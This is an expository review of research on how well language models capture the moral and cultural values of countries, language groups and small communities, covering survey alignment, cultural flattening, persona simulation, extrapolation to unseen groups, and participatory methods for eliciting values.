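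Some of the largest errors concerned violence. On a scale from −1 to 1, even the best group of models missed the national averages for wife beating by a mean of 0.37, or about 1.7 points on the survey's original ten-point scale. The 20 models gave wife beating an average score of −0.87. Since no score can go below −1, most of the larger errors must come from models rating it less acceptable than survey respondents did on average. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers counted refusals and "don't know" as 0, the middle of the scale, which makes a country look more tolerant of wife beating than the people who gave a rating were.

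Models can also fail by treating every country as average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with survey results on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, and far from the survey values. Such a model will seem to do well on any country with middling values. The study therefore measured both how close a model's answers for a country were to the survey and how far they were from the model's global average.

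### The same dilemmas in six languages

Many people write to a model in their own language without ever telling it which country they are from. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the language alone changes a model's moral judgments. The current version of the paper tests 13 models that anyone can download, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Eight of the models are 2026 releases, four sizes each of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. The others are three Llama models, OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B.

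Some of the dilemmas came from English or Chinese collections, which the researchers translated into the other languages. Another collection, UniMoral, had separate human judgments from speakers of each of the six languages. The researchers scored the models' agreement with these judgments from 0 to 1 using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. The average score was 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

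English speakers' judgments can't explain this advantage, because the researchers compared the Hindi answers with Hindi speakers' judgments. Writing in Chinese also didn't give the models an advantage on dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged. They did best on those in Russian. The Hindi score might be low partly because Hindi speakers disagreed more with each other. The researchers used majority votes, and narrow majorities are hard to predict.

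The reasons models gave varied less than their judgments. The researchers had Llama 3.3 classify the explanations from Qwen 3.5, the best performer. The most common reason was the consequences of an act in every language except Hindi, where it was duty. An expert checked the classification on 40 explanations, in English and Hindi only.

The researchers then looked for the values behind the models' decisions. In the translated dilemmas, they counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Across 264,897 decisions, dilemmas with more care words were more likely to get the verdict "permissible" in four of the six languages. For the native dilemmas, they instead used the human annotators' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, and care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

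The result shows that a pattern in translated items is poor evidence that a model follows the values of the people who speak the language. It doesn't establish that translation created the pattern, because the researchers changed the measure as well as the dilemmas, and a story can contain many words about care even if its readers don't rank care highly. They had also translated the word lists from English.

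Researchers can search the training text of OLMo 2, one of the 13 models. For each language, most of the web pages that shared phrases with the model's explanations were in that same language, yet similar kinds of moral reasoning appeared across languages. Matching phrases can't prove which pages influenced an answer, but this finding counts against the idea that adding more Hindi or Arabic text will by itself lead a model to reproduce local moral judgments.

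### Fourteen stories and their morals

All of these tests supply the dilemma or the answer options. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, instead asked people and models to write the moral of a story. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated each summary into 14 languages. Three people in each language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller ones: Gemma 3, Phi 3, Qwen 3 and two versions of Aya. The prompts told each model to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

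A computer measured how similar the morals were in meaning. The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini were closer to a typical human answer than two people's answers in the same language were to each other. But across languages, each model's morals varied less than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

Culture may have little to do with this result, which Wu and Piper describe as cultural flattening. Two people who wrote in the same language agreed only slightly more than two who wrote in different languages. The difference was 0.011 over a baseline similarity of 0.42, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. So most of the human variety came from individuals, and the models mainly lacked the variety that any group of readers would show. Wu and Piper compared a single model with many people, which would probably make the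 model look repetitive even if it captured each culture's outlook well.

Readers nonetheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those written by people from their own country and language. When they chose between two human morals, they slightly favoured the one from their own culture. Their preference for the model's morals suggests that members' approval may be an unreliable test of a description of their values. People may choose a sentence because it is well written and hard to disagree with, even if few of them would have written it.

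The morals also differed in the values they expressed. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label them using Schwartz's ten basic values. Both assigned common values such as security and benevolence to the models' morals more often than to the human ones, and rarer values such as power and hedonism less often. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 36 per cent of the human morals and in under 3 per cent of the models' morals. One German reader had written that fate takes strange paths. Schwartz's categories, which were made for surveys, fit the models' answers better than those of the people the models were supposed to represent.

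### Speaking as a member or as an outsider

A model may describe a group as outsiders see it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this on 16 groups in the United States defined by race, gender, age or disability. They collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and others imitating a group they did not belong to, and compared each set with answers from Llama 2, Wizard Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

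When asked what it is like to belong to a group, all four models tended to give answers that resembled outsiders' imitations of white people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see the issue differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person discussing immigration would have little reason to bring this up.

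Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that people rarely state their own identity when they write, so text containing the words "a blind person" is often written about blind people by someone else. The same may be true of much English writing about qeirat, which has to explain the word to foreigners. In the American study, replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought the answers closer to those of group members. But a name can't show that someone is blind, and the method helped less for white people.

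The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions. When asked about being non-binary, models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns, while one human participant wrote that he used both "he" and "they". Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

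Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on training that rewards the most likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model that only predicts text does best by matching the whole range of what people write, including the rarer answers. Later training on human ratings may do more to narrow the range, and Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on such ratings tend to spread their probabilities less evenly over the options. If so, developers might reduce flattening by changing that later stage, but they would still need a separate way to distinguish what a group's members say from what outsiders say about them.

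Some researchers already use simulated members of a group as evidence of its values. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models, including the Qwen 3.5 series, could recognise inappropriate values in texts in 14 languages, and found performance gaps between languages. To show that such a test must allow for cultural differences, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview play ten people of different nationalities and judge 500 answers to questions on public issues. The simulated German and Russian agreed less than 70 per cent of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of potential conflict between the two countries' values. However, the experiment measured only how Gemini portrays Germans and Russians, though real Germans and Russians may well disagree this much.

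### When the question's format changes the answer

A model that seems to match a country's values may do so under only one version of the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble. People's answers also shift with the order of options, but the study did not compare the models' shifts with people's.

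Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. When a program optimised the prompt using real survey answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. On these figures, a survey from another country would predict Nigerian opinion better than a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

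This result seems hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.90 in *EvalMORAAL*, perhaps partly because the two studies used different tasks. *EvalMORAAL* asked for a culture's general view on a continuous scale and averaged five replies, while Khan and colleagues had models choose among fixed options. National averages usually fall between the options, so even a sensible choice will often be some distance from them. Many individual Nigerians would also be further from the Nigerian average than another country's average is. But none of this can explain why the models' answers changed when only the order of the options did.

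The answer options can even make a model appear to hold a value. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later found a similar ranking when they gave the model four options that all favoured one country or the other. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may still be biased, since training may have taught it to give the tactful answer when one is available. But neither format alone justifies a claim about what the model values.

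Similar discrepancies appear between published studies. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.3 70B with the World Values Survey and found a correlation of 0.04. It scored the model by whether it gave a higher probability to sentences calling an act right or to sentences calling it wrong. The later *EvalMORAAL*, which has the same first author, used a closely related method with the same model and survey and reported 0.66. Three of the five pairs of moral terms were the same in both studies. Someone who read only one of the papers would conclude that the model knew either almost nothing or a good deal about moral differences, depending on which paper they read.

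Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running such tests, as many psychologists now do, and that they try to overturn their own results by changing the format. A researcher studying Iranian values could follow this advice by asking a model the same questions in several formats and in both Persian and English. If the model's answers differed, she would need Iranians' own answers to tell which to believe. Even a perfect match with the Iranians' answers would cover only the values that the survey had asked about.

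## Groups missing from a model's training data

A researcher who asks a model about Iranian values can compare its answers with a survey. For many small communities no survey exists, and these are the communities for which she might most want a model's help. How far she could trust it depends partly on the sense in which a community is missing from the model's training data. There are at least three:

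- The training text contains nothing that members of the group wrote, and little or nothing about them.
- The training text describes the group, but outsiders wrote all of it.
- The training text includes plenty by and about the group, but researchers left the group's survey answers out of fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a model to a particular task.

Nigerians write a great deal of English online, so a model has almost certainly learned from their text even if a researcher withholds their survey answers. But when a community has no writing and only one ethnography, whatever a model produces about its values must come from the ethnographer's wording or from what people have written about other groups. A model that had learned about the Azande only from Evans-Pritchard might call their beliefs "mystical notions", although no Zande had described them that way.

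Most experiments test only the effect of missing survey answers, because leaving a country out of a table is easier than removing a group's text, which requires training a model again from the beginning. *MAPLE* (2026) describes an experiment that did this, in which researchers trained small models on text from four continents and then left out one continent at a time. Leaving out America did the least damage, perhaps because people elsewhere write so much about it. Few small communities get that much attention. The experiment also used questions about particular places, not values.

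### Inferring a group's answers from a few examples

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) tried to use a few of a new group's survey answers to predict the rest.

1. A language model converts each question, joined to one of its answer options, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A separate, smaller network receives these numbers for some of the questions, along with the share of a group that chose each option.
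3. The network predicts the group's answers to the remaining questions, and training adjusts it to reduce the errors.
4. The researchers repeat this with many groups, dividing the questions differently each time.
5. For a new group, the network receives a few answered questions and predicts the rest without further training.

The numbers for a question are the same for every group, so the network can distinguish groups only by their answers. It doesn't need a group's name.

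Suppose that in every training group, the share of people who say divorce is never justifiable is half the share who say religion is very important. If 60 per cent of a new group say religion is very important, the network will predict that 30 per cent say divorce is never justifiable. The real network can learn more complicated patterns from many answers, but its predictions still depend on a new group's answers being related in the same way as other groups' answers. If a devout community had always allowed divorce, the network would probably get the community's views on divorce wrong unless one of the examples revealed them.

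Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 American demographic groups with 500 questions and on 14 countries with 2,554. They trained the network on 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the groups and gave it 15 or 20 examples from each of the others. On average, it scored 7.1 per cent higher than the next best method for the American groups and 8.4 per cent higher for the countries. For Nigeria, fewer than ten examples were enough to improve the match. By contrast, adding the American groups' examples to a language model's prompt made its predictions worse. All the questions were multiple choice and in English. The percentages are relative to the next best method, so they don't measure how close the predictions came to people's answers.

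### Leaving out whole countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven models on answers to 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries. They then tested the models on two groups of countries that were absent from the fine-tuning data, eight in Africa and eleven with middling national incomes. Two countries were in both groups. The prompt named the country, so a model could use anything it had learned about Kenya or Tunisia from ordinary text.

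The researchers also ran a control in which they replaced the country's name with another chosen at random. The table gives the results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in the African countries. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual answers match perfectly.

| | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| After fine-tuning, wrong country named | 0.826 | 0.751 |
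| After fine-tuning, right country named | 0.881 | 0.783 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with countries whose answers were not in the training data. But about three-quarters of the improvement on familiar questions remained when the prompt named the wrong country, and more than half remained for each of the seven models. Most of what the models learned was therefore how people in general answer these questions, such as which options are popular almost everywhere. This test may overstate the effect, since a wrong country chosen at random will sometimes be similar to the right one.

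The rest of the improvement, from 0.826 to 0.881, depended on the country. This is modest evidence that a model can combine what it learned from a country's text with what it learned from other countries' answers. The fine-tuned models' predictions still varied less from country to country than people's answers did. The reported scores also don't cover the 35 questions about religious and ethical values, which matter most to someone describing a morality, because those questions were used only to monitor training.

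Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, got a more impressive result with groups in the United States. They fine-tuned models on the answers of 22 groups, then tested them on new questions and on groups outside the 22. For people aged 18 to 29, fine-tuning reduced the error of Llama 2 7B from 0.185 to 0.096. Two samples from the same group would differ by about 0.023, so fine-tuning removed 55 per cent of the avoidable error. On average, it removed 44.7 per cent for the new age groups, almost as much as the 46.7 per cent for the groups used in training.

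However, only the labels for these age groups were new. The answers of a 70-year-old Republican woman in the South, for example, would already have been included in the training data for women, Republicans and Southerners. The same is true of education. Suh and colleagues trained the model on people who hadn't finished high school and on college graduates, and it then reproduced the pattern of disagreement among six levels of education, including the three between those two. They leave open why the model generalises so well and when it might fail.

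### What a model can borrow from similar groups

The case for extrapolation is stronger if communities have a lot in common. Taylor thought there were human constants in every way of life, and people everywhere have to raise children, deal with illness and settle quarrels. A model that has learned how hundreds of communities handle these things starts with much relevant information about the next one. An anthropologist also arrives with expectations she formed elsewhere, and Gadamer thought she could not begin without them.

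Many communities also have neighbours with similar views. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that people in Jordan, Libya and Egypt give very similar survey answers, and that answers from Bangladesh, China and Myanmar have little in common with those of other countries. Cao and colleagues held out Libya and Egypt but not Jordan, so their models may have learned much about both countries from Jordanian answers. A model that had to predict answers from Bangladesh, China or Myanmar would have no similar country to learn from.

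Two studies of online comments fit the idea that extrapolation works where the missing group resembles the ones a model has learned from, though neither study measured values. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained programs to detect hate speech using all but one of a group of similar languages, such as Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian. The programs usually did about as well on the missing language as if it had been included. *GENDIS* (2026) classified comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its programs did much worse on a country left out of training, and the drop was largest for India.

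The topic matters as well as the group. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small model on American opinion polls and found that it improved on new topics only to the extent that they were related to the training topics, as politics is to trust in institutions. It would be hard to teach a model a value by training it on other topics if that value is connected to the rest of a community's life in unfamiliar ways.

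Fine-tuning a model on a country's answers does not guarantee that it will represent that country accurately either. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models on 15 World Values Survey questions from twelve countries, including Nigeria, and tested them on six other questions from the same countries, with each prompt describing one real respondent. The most accurate model predicted 57.9 per cent of the answers correctly, but giving every respondent their country's most common answer would have scored 63.2 per cent. The model's answers had half the spread of people's answers overall and 70 to 87 per cent of it in the Western countries, but only 11 per cent in Nigeria, which makes Nigerians appear to hardly disagree with one another.

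*PLURAL* (2026) also starts from survey answers, turning those from 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people judged the resulting responses more representative of their national values. This is encouraging for countries that have been surveyed, but the method can't be used where there is no survey data.

### A language learned from one book

Translation research comes closer to the case of a group that only outsiders have described. Kalamang is a Papuan language with "virtually no web presence", according to *Cartridges* (2025), and *SIEVE* (2026) describes the online material as essentially one grammar book. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues had models translate between Kalamang and English using material from this book, along with a word list and some translated sentences.

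*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the original system scored 45.8 out of 100 when translating into Kalamang, based on how many short strings of letters its translations shared with correct ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book describing the language at once, later scored 59.1, more than the human learner in the comparison. These scores are limited evidence that a model can learn a language from an outsider's description. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the tests had only 50 short, easy sentences each and that the human learner was not fluent.

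They also tested which part of the book helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, all with English translations, from the grammar explanations, which made up more than four-fifths of the text, and gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their scores use a version of the measure that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
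|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the book's examples. Adding the explanations made no real difference to translation into English and helped a little with translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues found that this gain could be predicted from how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt. A small translation program trained only on the examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

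Gemini could make some use of grammar in other tasks. Adding a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features to the examples made it better at telling a correct sentence from one with its words rearranged. Researchers have since tried to train models to use such material in translation, through reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) and through worked steps of grammatical analysis in *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026). So the 2024 result, which describes how certain models used one book, may not hold for later models.

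An ethnography can also contain both explanations of a value and examples of members praising or blaming someone. If learning to apply a value is like learning to translate Kalamang, a model would learn to apply *qeirat* better from fifty remarks about particular quarrels than from a chapter on Iranian honour. This is only an analogy, and a model can translate a sentence by finding similar ones and matching their parts, whereas someone with what MacIntyre called a second first language understands the sentence before she translates it. A model might apply *qeirat* equally well by matching new quarrels to remarks about earlier ones, without learning why anyone cares about them.

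The direction of translation matters too. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explains that a model can often translate reasonably well from a little-known language into a well-known one, because it can build a sensible sentence from the meanings of the words. A model that describes a remote community's values in English can likewise fill gaps with whatever usually makes sense in English, and the result will read well even where it is wrong. Aycock and colleagues had no proficient Kalamang speakers to check the translations, but *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* repeated the experiment with Kanuri, an African language, and had native speakers judge fluency and accuracy.

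### Every answer right and a value missing

Suppose a fishing community values *mirel*, the quality of never settling a debt with a neighbour exactly. A man who borrows six hooks gives back five or seven, so that one of the two still owes the other and has a reason to visit. If he gives back exactly six, the lender understands that the borrower wants nothing more to do with him.

In a survey of the community, 92 per cent of members say it is important to help neighbours, 81 per cent say they trust the people who live near them, and 88 per cent say it is never justifiable to avoid paying what you owe. A model that was given none of these answers predicts all three figures exactly. When a newcomer asks the model how to return six borrowed hooks, it recommends returning all six promptly, with thanks, and he hurts the lender's feelings by following that advice.

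The model's predictions were right because another community along the coast, which it had learned about, gives the same answers. People there think that a good neighbour repays every hook. Both communities disapprove of avoiding a debt, but in the first, a man who returns five hooks isn't avoiding anything, because he is showing that he means to come back. Since the two communities answer all three questions alike, a score on those questions couldn't show which of them the model's advice would suit. A question about exact repayment would distinguish them, but a researcher would have to suspect the difference to think of asking it.

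The example shows that correct predictions are poor evidence that a model has the concept. It doesn't show that models can't learn about mirel, since a human visitor with only the survey results would make the same mistake. But the visitor can notice that the lender is offended and ask why, while the model gets that chance only if somebody tells it what happened.

The objection to extrapolation weakens as the questions become more varied. If McDowell is right, an outsider who doesn't see the point of a moral word will eventually misapply it. A model that kept correctly predicting members' judgments about mirel in unfamiliar cases, such as borrowed money, a favour at a funeral or a debt between brothers, would then be hard to dismiss as merely matching patterns. Williams thought a sympathetic observer could understand a value without sharing it, so the model might understand mirel even if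 it doesn't care about its neighbours.

### Results that would count for each side

A fair test would need a community that is missing from the training text. Researchers could check that it is missing by using a model whose training text they can search, such as OLMo 2. They would give the model a few dozen remarks by members about particular cases and ask it to predict what members would say about new ones. At least some of the new cases should be ones on which members would disagree with the most similar community in the training text, because the model could predict the others correctly from text about that community.

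If the model predicted members' judgments in these cases better than someone who copied the similar community's answers, that would be evidence of extrapolation. Its predictions should also get worse when researchers replace the remarks with another community's, just as Cao and colleagues' models did worse with the wrong country's name. The most persuasive result would be for the model to draw a distinction that no question had mentioned, for example by advising the newcomer against returning exactly six hooks and giving a reason that members agreed with.

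If the model did well only where the new community resembled known ones, or if replacing the remarks made little difference, that would be evidence against extrapolation. A model could also predict the total for each question correctly but miss how the answers are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore compares the correlations between answers as well as the answers to each question. In the fishing community, a model might correctly predict how many people would return seven hooks and how many trust their neighbours, but not that these are mostly the same people.

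Cao and colleagues' control is a partial version of this test. Naming the right country helped, but much less than learning how people in general respond. The control also compared predictions only with answers to a fixed list of questions. To test whether a model could recognise something like mirel, researchers would have to get both the remarks and the verdicts from members of the community.

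## Eliciting values in a community's own terms

A description of a community's values can draw on its members' own remarks and judgments and still use the researcher's concepts. For example, a researcher can interview a hundred Iranians and sort their answers under headings she chose beforehand. For any method of value elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people to state or reveal what they value, it helps to ask who writes the questions, who interprets the answers and who can reject the result. In most surveys, researchers write the questions and interpret the answers, and respondents can't reject the result because they never see it.

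*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study that did show people their results. Participants chatted with a language model, which then rated how much they cared about each of Schwartz's 19 values. They also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and later compared charts of the two sets of results without knowing which was which. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. The model did well where survey items were ambiguous, but badly on values that never came up in conversation. One participant seemed to accept the model's rating of a value nobody had mentioned. Both charts used Schwartz's categories, so participants could reject a score but couldn't add a value.

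### Interviews that end in a values card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted a better way to decide which values should guide an AI system, and they let participants help word the values. Following Charles Taylor, they defined a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that matters to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

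Their procedure, moral graph elicitation, has six steps.

1. A participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who won't do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The participant says what the chatbot should consider in its reply.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant. If she offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices she has made herself, or about a person she admires, and what she or that person paid attention to.
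3. GPT-4 drafts a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. She edits it until she is satisfied.
4. The researchers merge duplicate cards. GPT-4 then groups related values and writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another.
5. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation.
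6. An algorithm called PageRank ranks the values. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D gets credit from both judgments. A simple count of votes would ignore the first.

The cards can distinguish values that share a name. One card under "honesty" is about admitting the limits of one's evidence, another is about not being misunderstood, and a third is about saying only what feels true to oneself. Interviews like these might also distinguish a Tehran student's idea of *qeirat* from her grandfather's.

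The researchers tried the procedure on 500 people who matched the American population in age, sex and politics. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Almost all participants (97 per cent) arrived at a card, and 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the values of people with relevant experience will generally rise in this way without anyone choosing experts beforehand, but this result covers only one value on one question.

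Eighty-nine per cent of those asked also said their own value had ended up in a fair position. But the researchers showed each person one value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, which could make almost any position look reasonable. People may also have approved of the cards partly because GPT-4 writes well, as Wu and Piper's readers did when they preferred its morals to those of their compatriots.

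A card also can't hold everything a participant wants to say. If she says that abortion is murder, her card might record only that a girl considering an abortion needs to talk to someone older and wiser, which many supporters of abortion rights could accept. The researchers leave out her claim about abortion deliberately, because they regard such slogans as ideological and think that many conflicts disappear once people describe what they attend to. But some of the conflict may disappear only because the cards omit the claims people disagree about.

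So participants can correct a card but not the definition of a value that determines its format. All three researchers later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which defends "thick models of value" that take a position on what values are. Taking some position is probably unavoidable. Still, a list of what a man attends to would be an odd way to record qeirat, because readers would learn what he notices but not who counts as his *namoos* or why he owes them anything.

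### When the voters speak different languages

Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how well their procedure would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. If participants didn't share a language, the interviews might change less than the other steps, since GPT-4 could interview an Iranian in Persian and she could correct the card describing her values. Problems would arise when other people had to read her card.

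Suppose Iranian and English participants contribute to the same graph, and an Iranian writes a card called "qeirat" about standing up for her family when someone slights them. If a translator calls it "Honour", the researchers may merge it with an English card about keeping one's word. If the title stays in Persian, English voters have to rely on the card's list of things to attend to, which is itself a translation.

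The stories would cause more trouble. GPT-4 might describe a man who always answered for his wife until she told him she wanted to speak for herself. It could equally describe a man who always let his wife speak for herself until he learned, after a car crash, how alone she had felt. Each story makes the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit that a convincing one might sway people. MacIntyre thought only people who had learned both traditions from the inside could judge such a change, but most of these voters would know only one. If the English outnumbered the Iranians, they would also decide most of the arrows, and PageRank would spread the effects to other values.

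The organisers could instead build a graph for each language and let only bilinguals draw arrows between them. That would be closer to what MacIntyre had in mind. But it would give a few bilinguals a great deal of influence, and participants who spoke only one language couldn't check their decisions.

### Asking people what a picture gets wrong

Participants can also set the standards others use to judge descriptions of them. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tried this for AI-generated images with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. They thought researchers usually judged such images too "thinly", by counting skin tones or measuring how closely an image resembles a reference photograph. They took the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz. In Ryle's example, describing a wink thinly means reporting that someone closed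 one eye, while describing it thickly means explaining what the wink meant.

The participants wrote requests for images, such as "a group of Punjabi women in front of Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore", and then commented on whether each result was a good representation of their culture. The researchers purposely didn't define "good" or "representation", and left the participants to argue about both in four-hour workshops.

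From these discussions, Qadri and colleagues drew five standards.

- Incorrectness: the image gets a physical thing wrong, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- Missingness: it leaves out something people expect. One Sri Lankan noticed that none of the pictures had beaches, although the country is an island.
- Specificity: it shows a neighbouring group's version of something, such as a sari from another region.
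- Coherence: the parts don't belong together, or people behave as nobody there would. A Pakistani participant said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but in the picture they wore jewellery and looked ready for a picnic.
- Connotation: each detail is possible, but the whole suggests something false, as when every Pakistani man has a beard.

Only the first objection is easy to check against a photograph. Participants often couldn't explain the others and said things like "there's a vibe", so those would be hard to turn into rules an outsider could apply.

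"Missingness" is especially useful for describing values because a fixed list of questions can't reveal it. Members of the fishing community could read a model's account of how neighbours should treat each other and say that it leaves out *mirel*.

Workshop participants also disagreed with one another. Some Pakistani participants wanted images of women in Western clothes, so that foreigners wouldn't think the country backward, while others replied that most women in the bazaar don't dress that way. One participant thought that officials would want the images "whitewashed", but that ordinary people wanted the stray cats and electricity poles. Participants could reject any image and argue about the standards, but the researchers sorted the arguments into five categories.

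### Samiksha, a programme in India

Community organisations play a larger part in Samiksha, a programme for testing chatbots in India. Three bodies run it: Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI, and Karya, which pays people across India for work on language data. In *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the Collective Intelligence Project says it starts with the communities who will use a chatbot and builds "evaluation criteria from their expertise".

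*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2025) describes the health pilot. The researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen of Karya's workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many were about more than medicine. One woman asked whether to follow the older women at home, who said to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth, or the hospital's doctors, who stopped mothers from doing so.

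The researchers' sample questions shaped what workers wrote. After seeing a sample about snake bites, several workers asked about rat bites. After seeing one about why pregnant women shouldn't eat mango or jackfruit, a worker asked the same about papaya. The researchers plan to give less specific samples in future.

The organisations had firm views about good answers. One said that if a woman's family opposes her taking a training course, a chatbot should acknowledge her family situation, not reply, "It's your individual freedom, just avoid your family." The researchers condensed what they heard into four criteria: whether an answer is clear, helpful, accurate, and complete without being wordy. None of these criteria is about family, so an evaluator could mark that reply down as unhelpful and the score wouldn't show why, though the evaluator's recorded explanation might.

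The organisations also disagreed. One favoured reassurance even if it was slightly misleading, and another wanted complete answers with references. Several warned that they couldn't speak for users. Hamna and colleagues plan to let them review the criteria before later rounds begin, and to pay them, which the pilot didn't do.

The programme has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, though Karya puts the number of questions at over 20,000. In the larger version, specialists and civil-society partners check a sample of the evaluators' judgments. This makes sense for judging whether papaya leaves cure dengue, but less for judging whether an answer respects a woman's position in her family, because a doctor has no special authority on that.

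Some Indigenous language projects give communities a power to refuse that Samiksha's participants don't have. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes a team that tests or releases a tool only with the community's express permission, because the tool might produce offensive language. According to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Māori data sovereignty means that anyone who uses Māori data must follow Māori laws and standards. Inuit partners in *IKTRACE* (2026), a project that analyses how academic papers present Indigenous knowledge, claimed the right to control how writers portray their communities.

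A right to refuse protects people better than a chance to comment, but members may disagree about who should exercise it for the community. Refusal also has a drawback, because if a community keeps its texts away from developers, models will go on describing it in outsiders' words.

### Whether a model can be a partner in interpretation

In moral graph elicitation, a model interviews people and drafts their values cards, much as a human researcher might. Gadamer thought an interpreter had to do more than ask good questions. She also had to be open to having her own expectations proved wrong, and the exchange had to change both sides.

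Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, argue that language models do interpret, though not as people do, and call them "interpretive partners". Most current ones are transformers, which turn each word into a list of numbers and repeatedly adjust those numbers based on the surrounding words. So "qeirat" gets different numbers in a sentence about a rival than in one about a football team. Kommers and colleagues compare this process to the hermeneutic circle.

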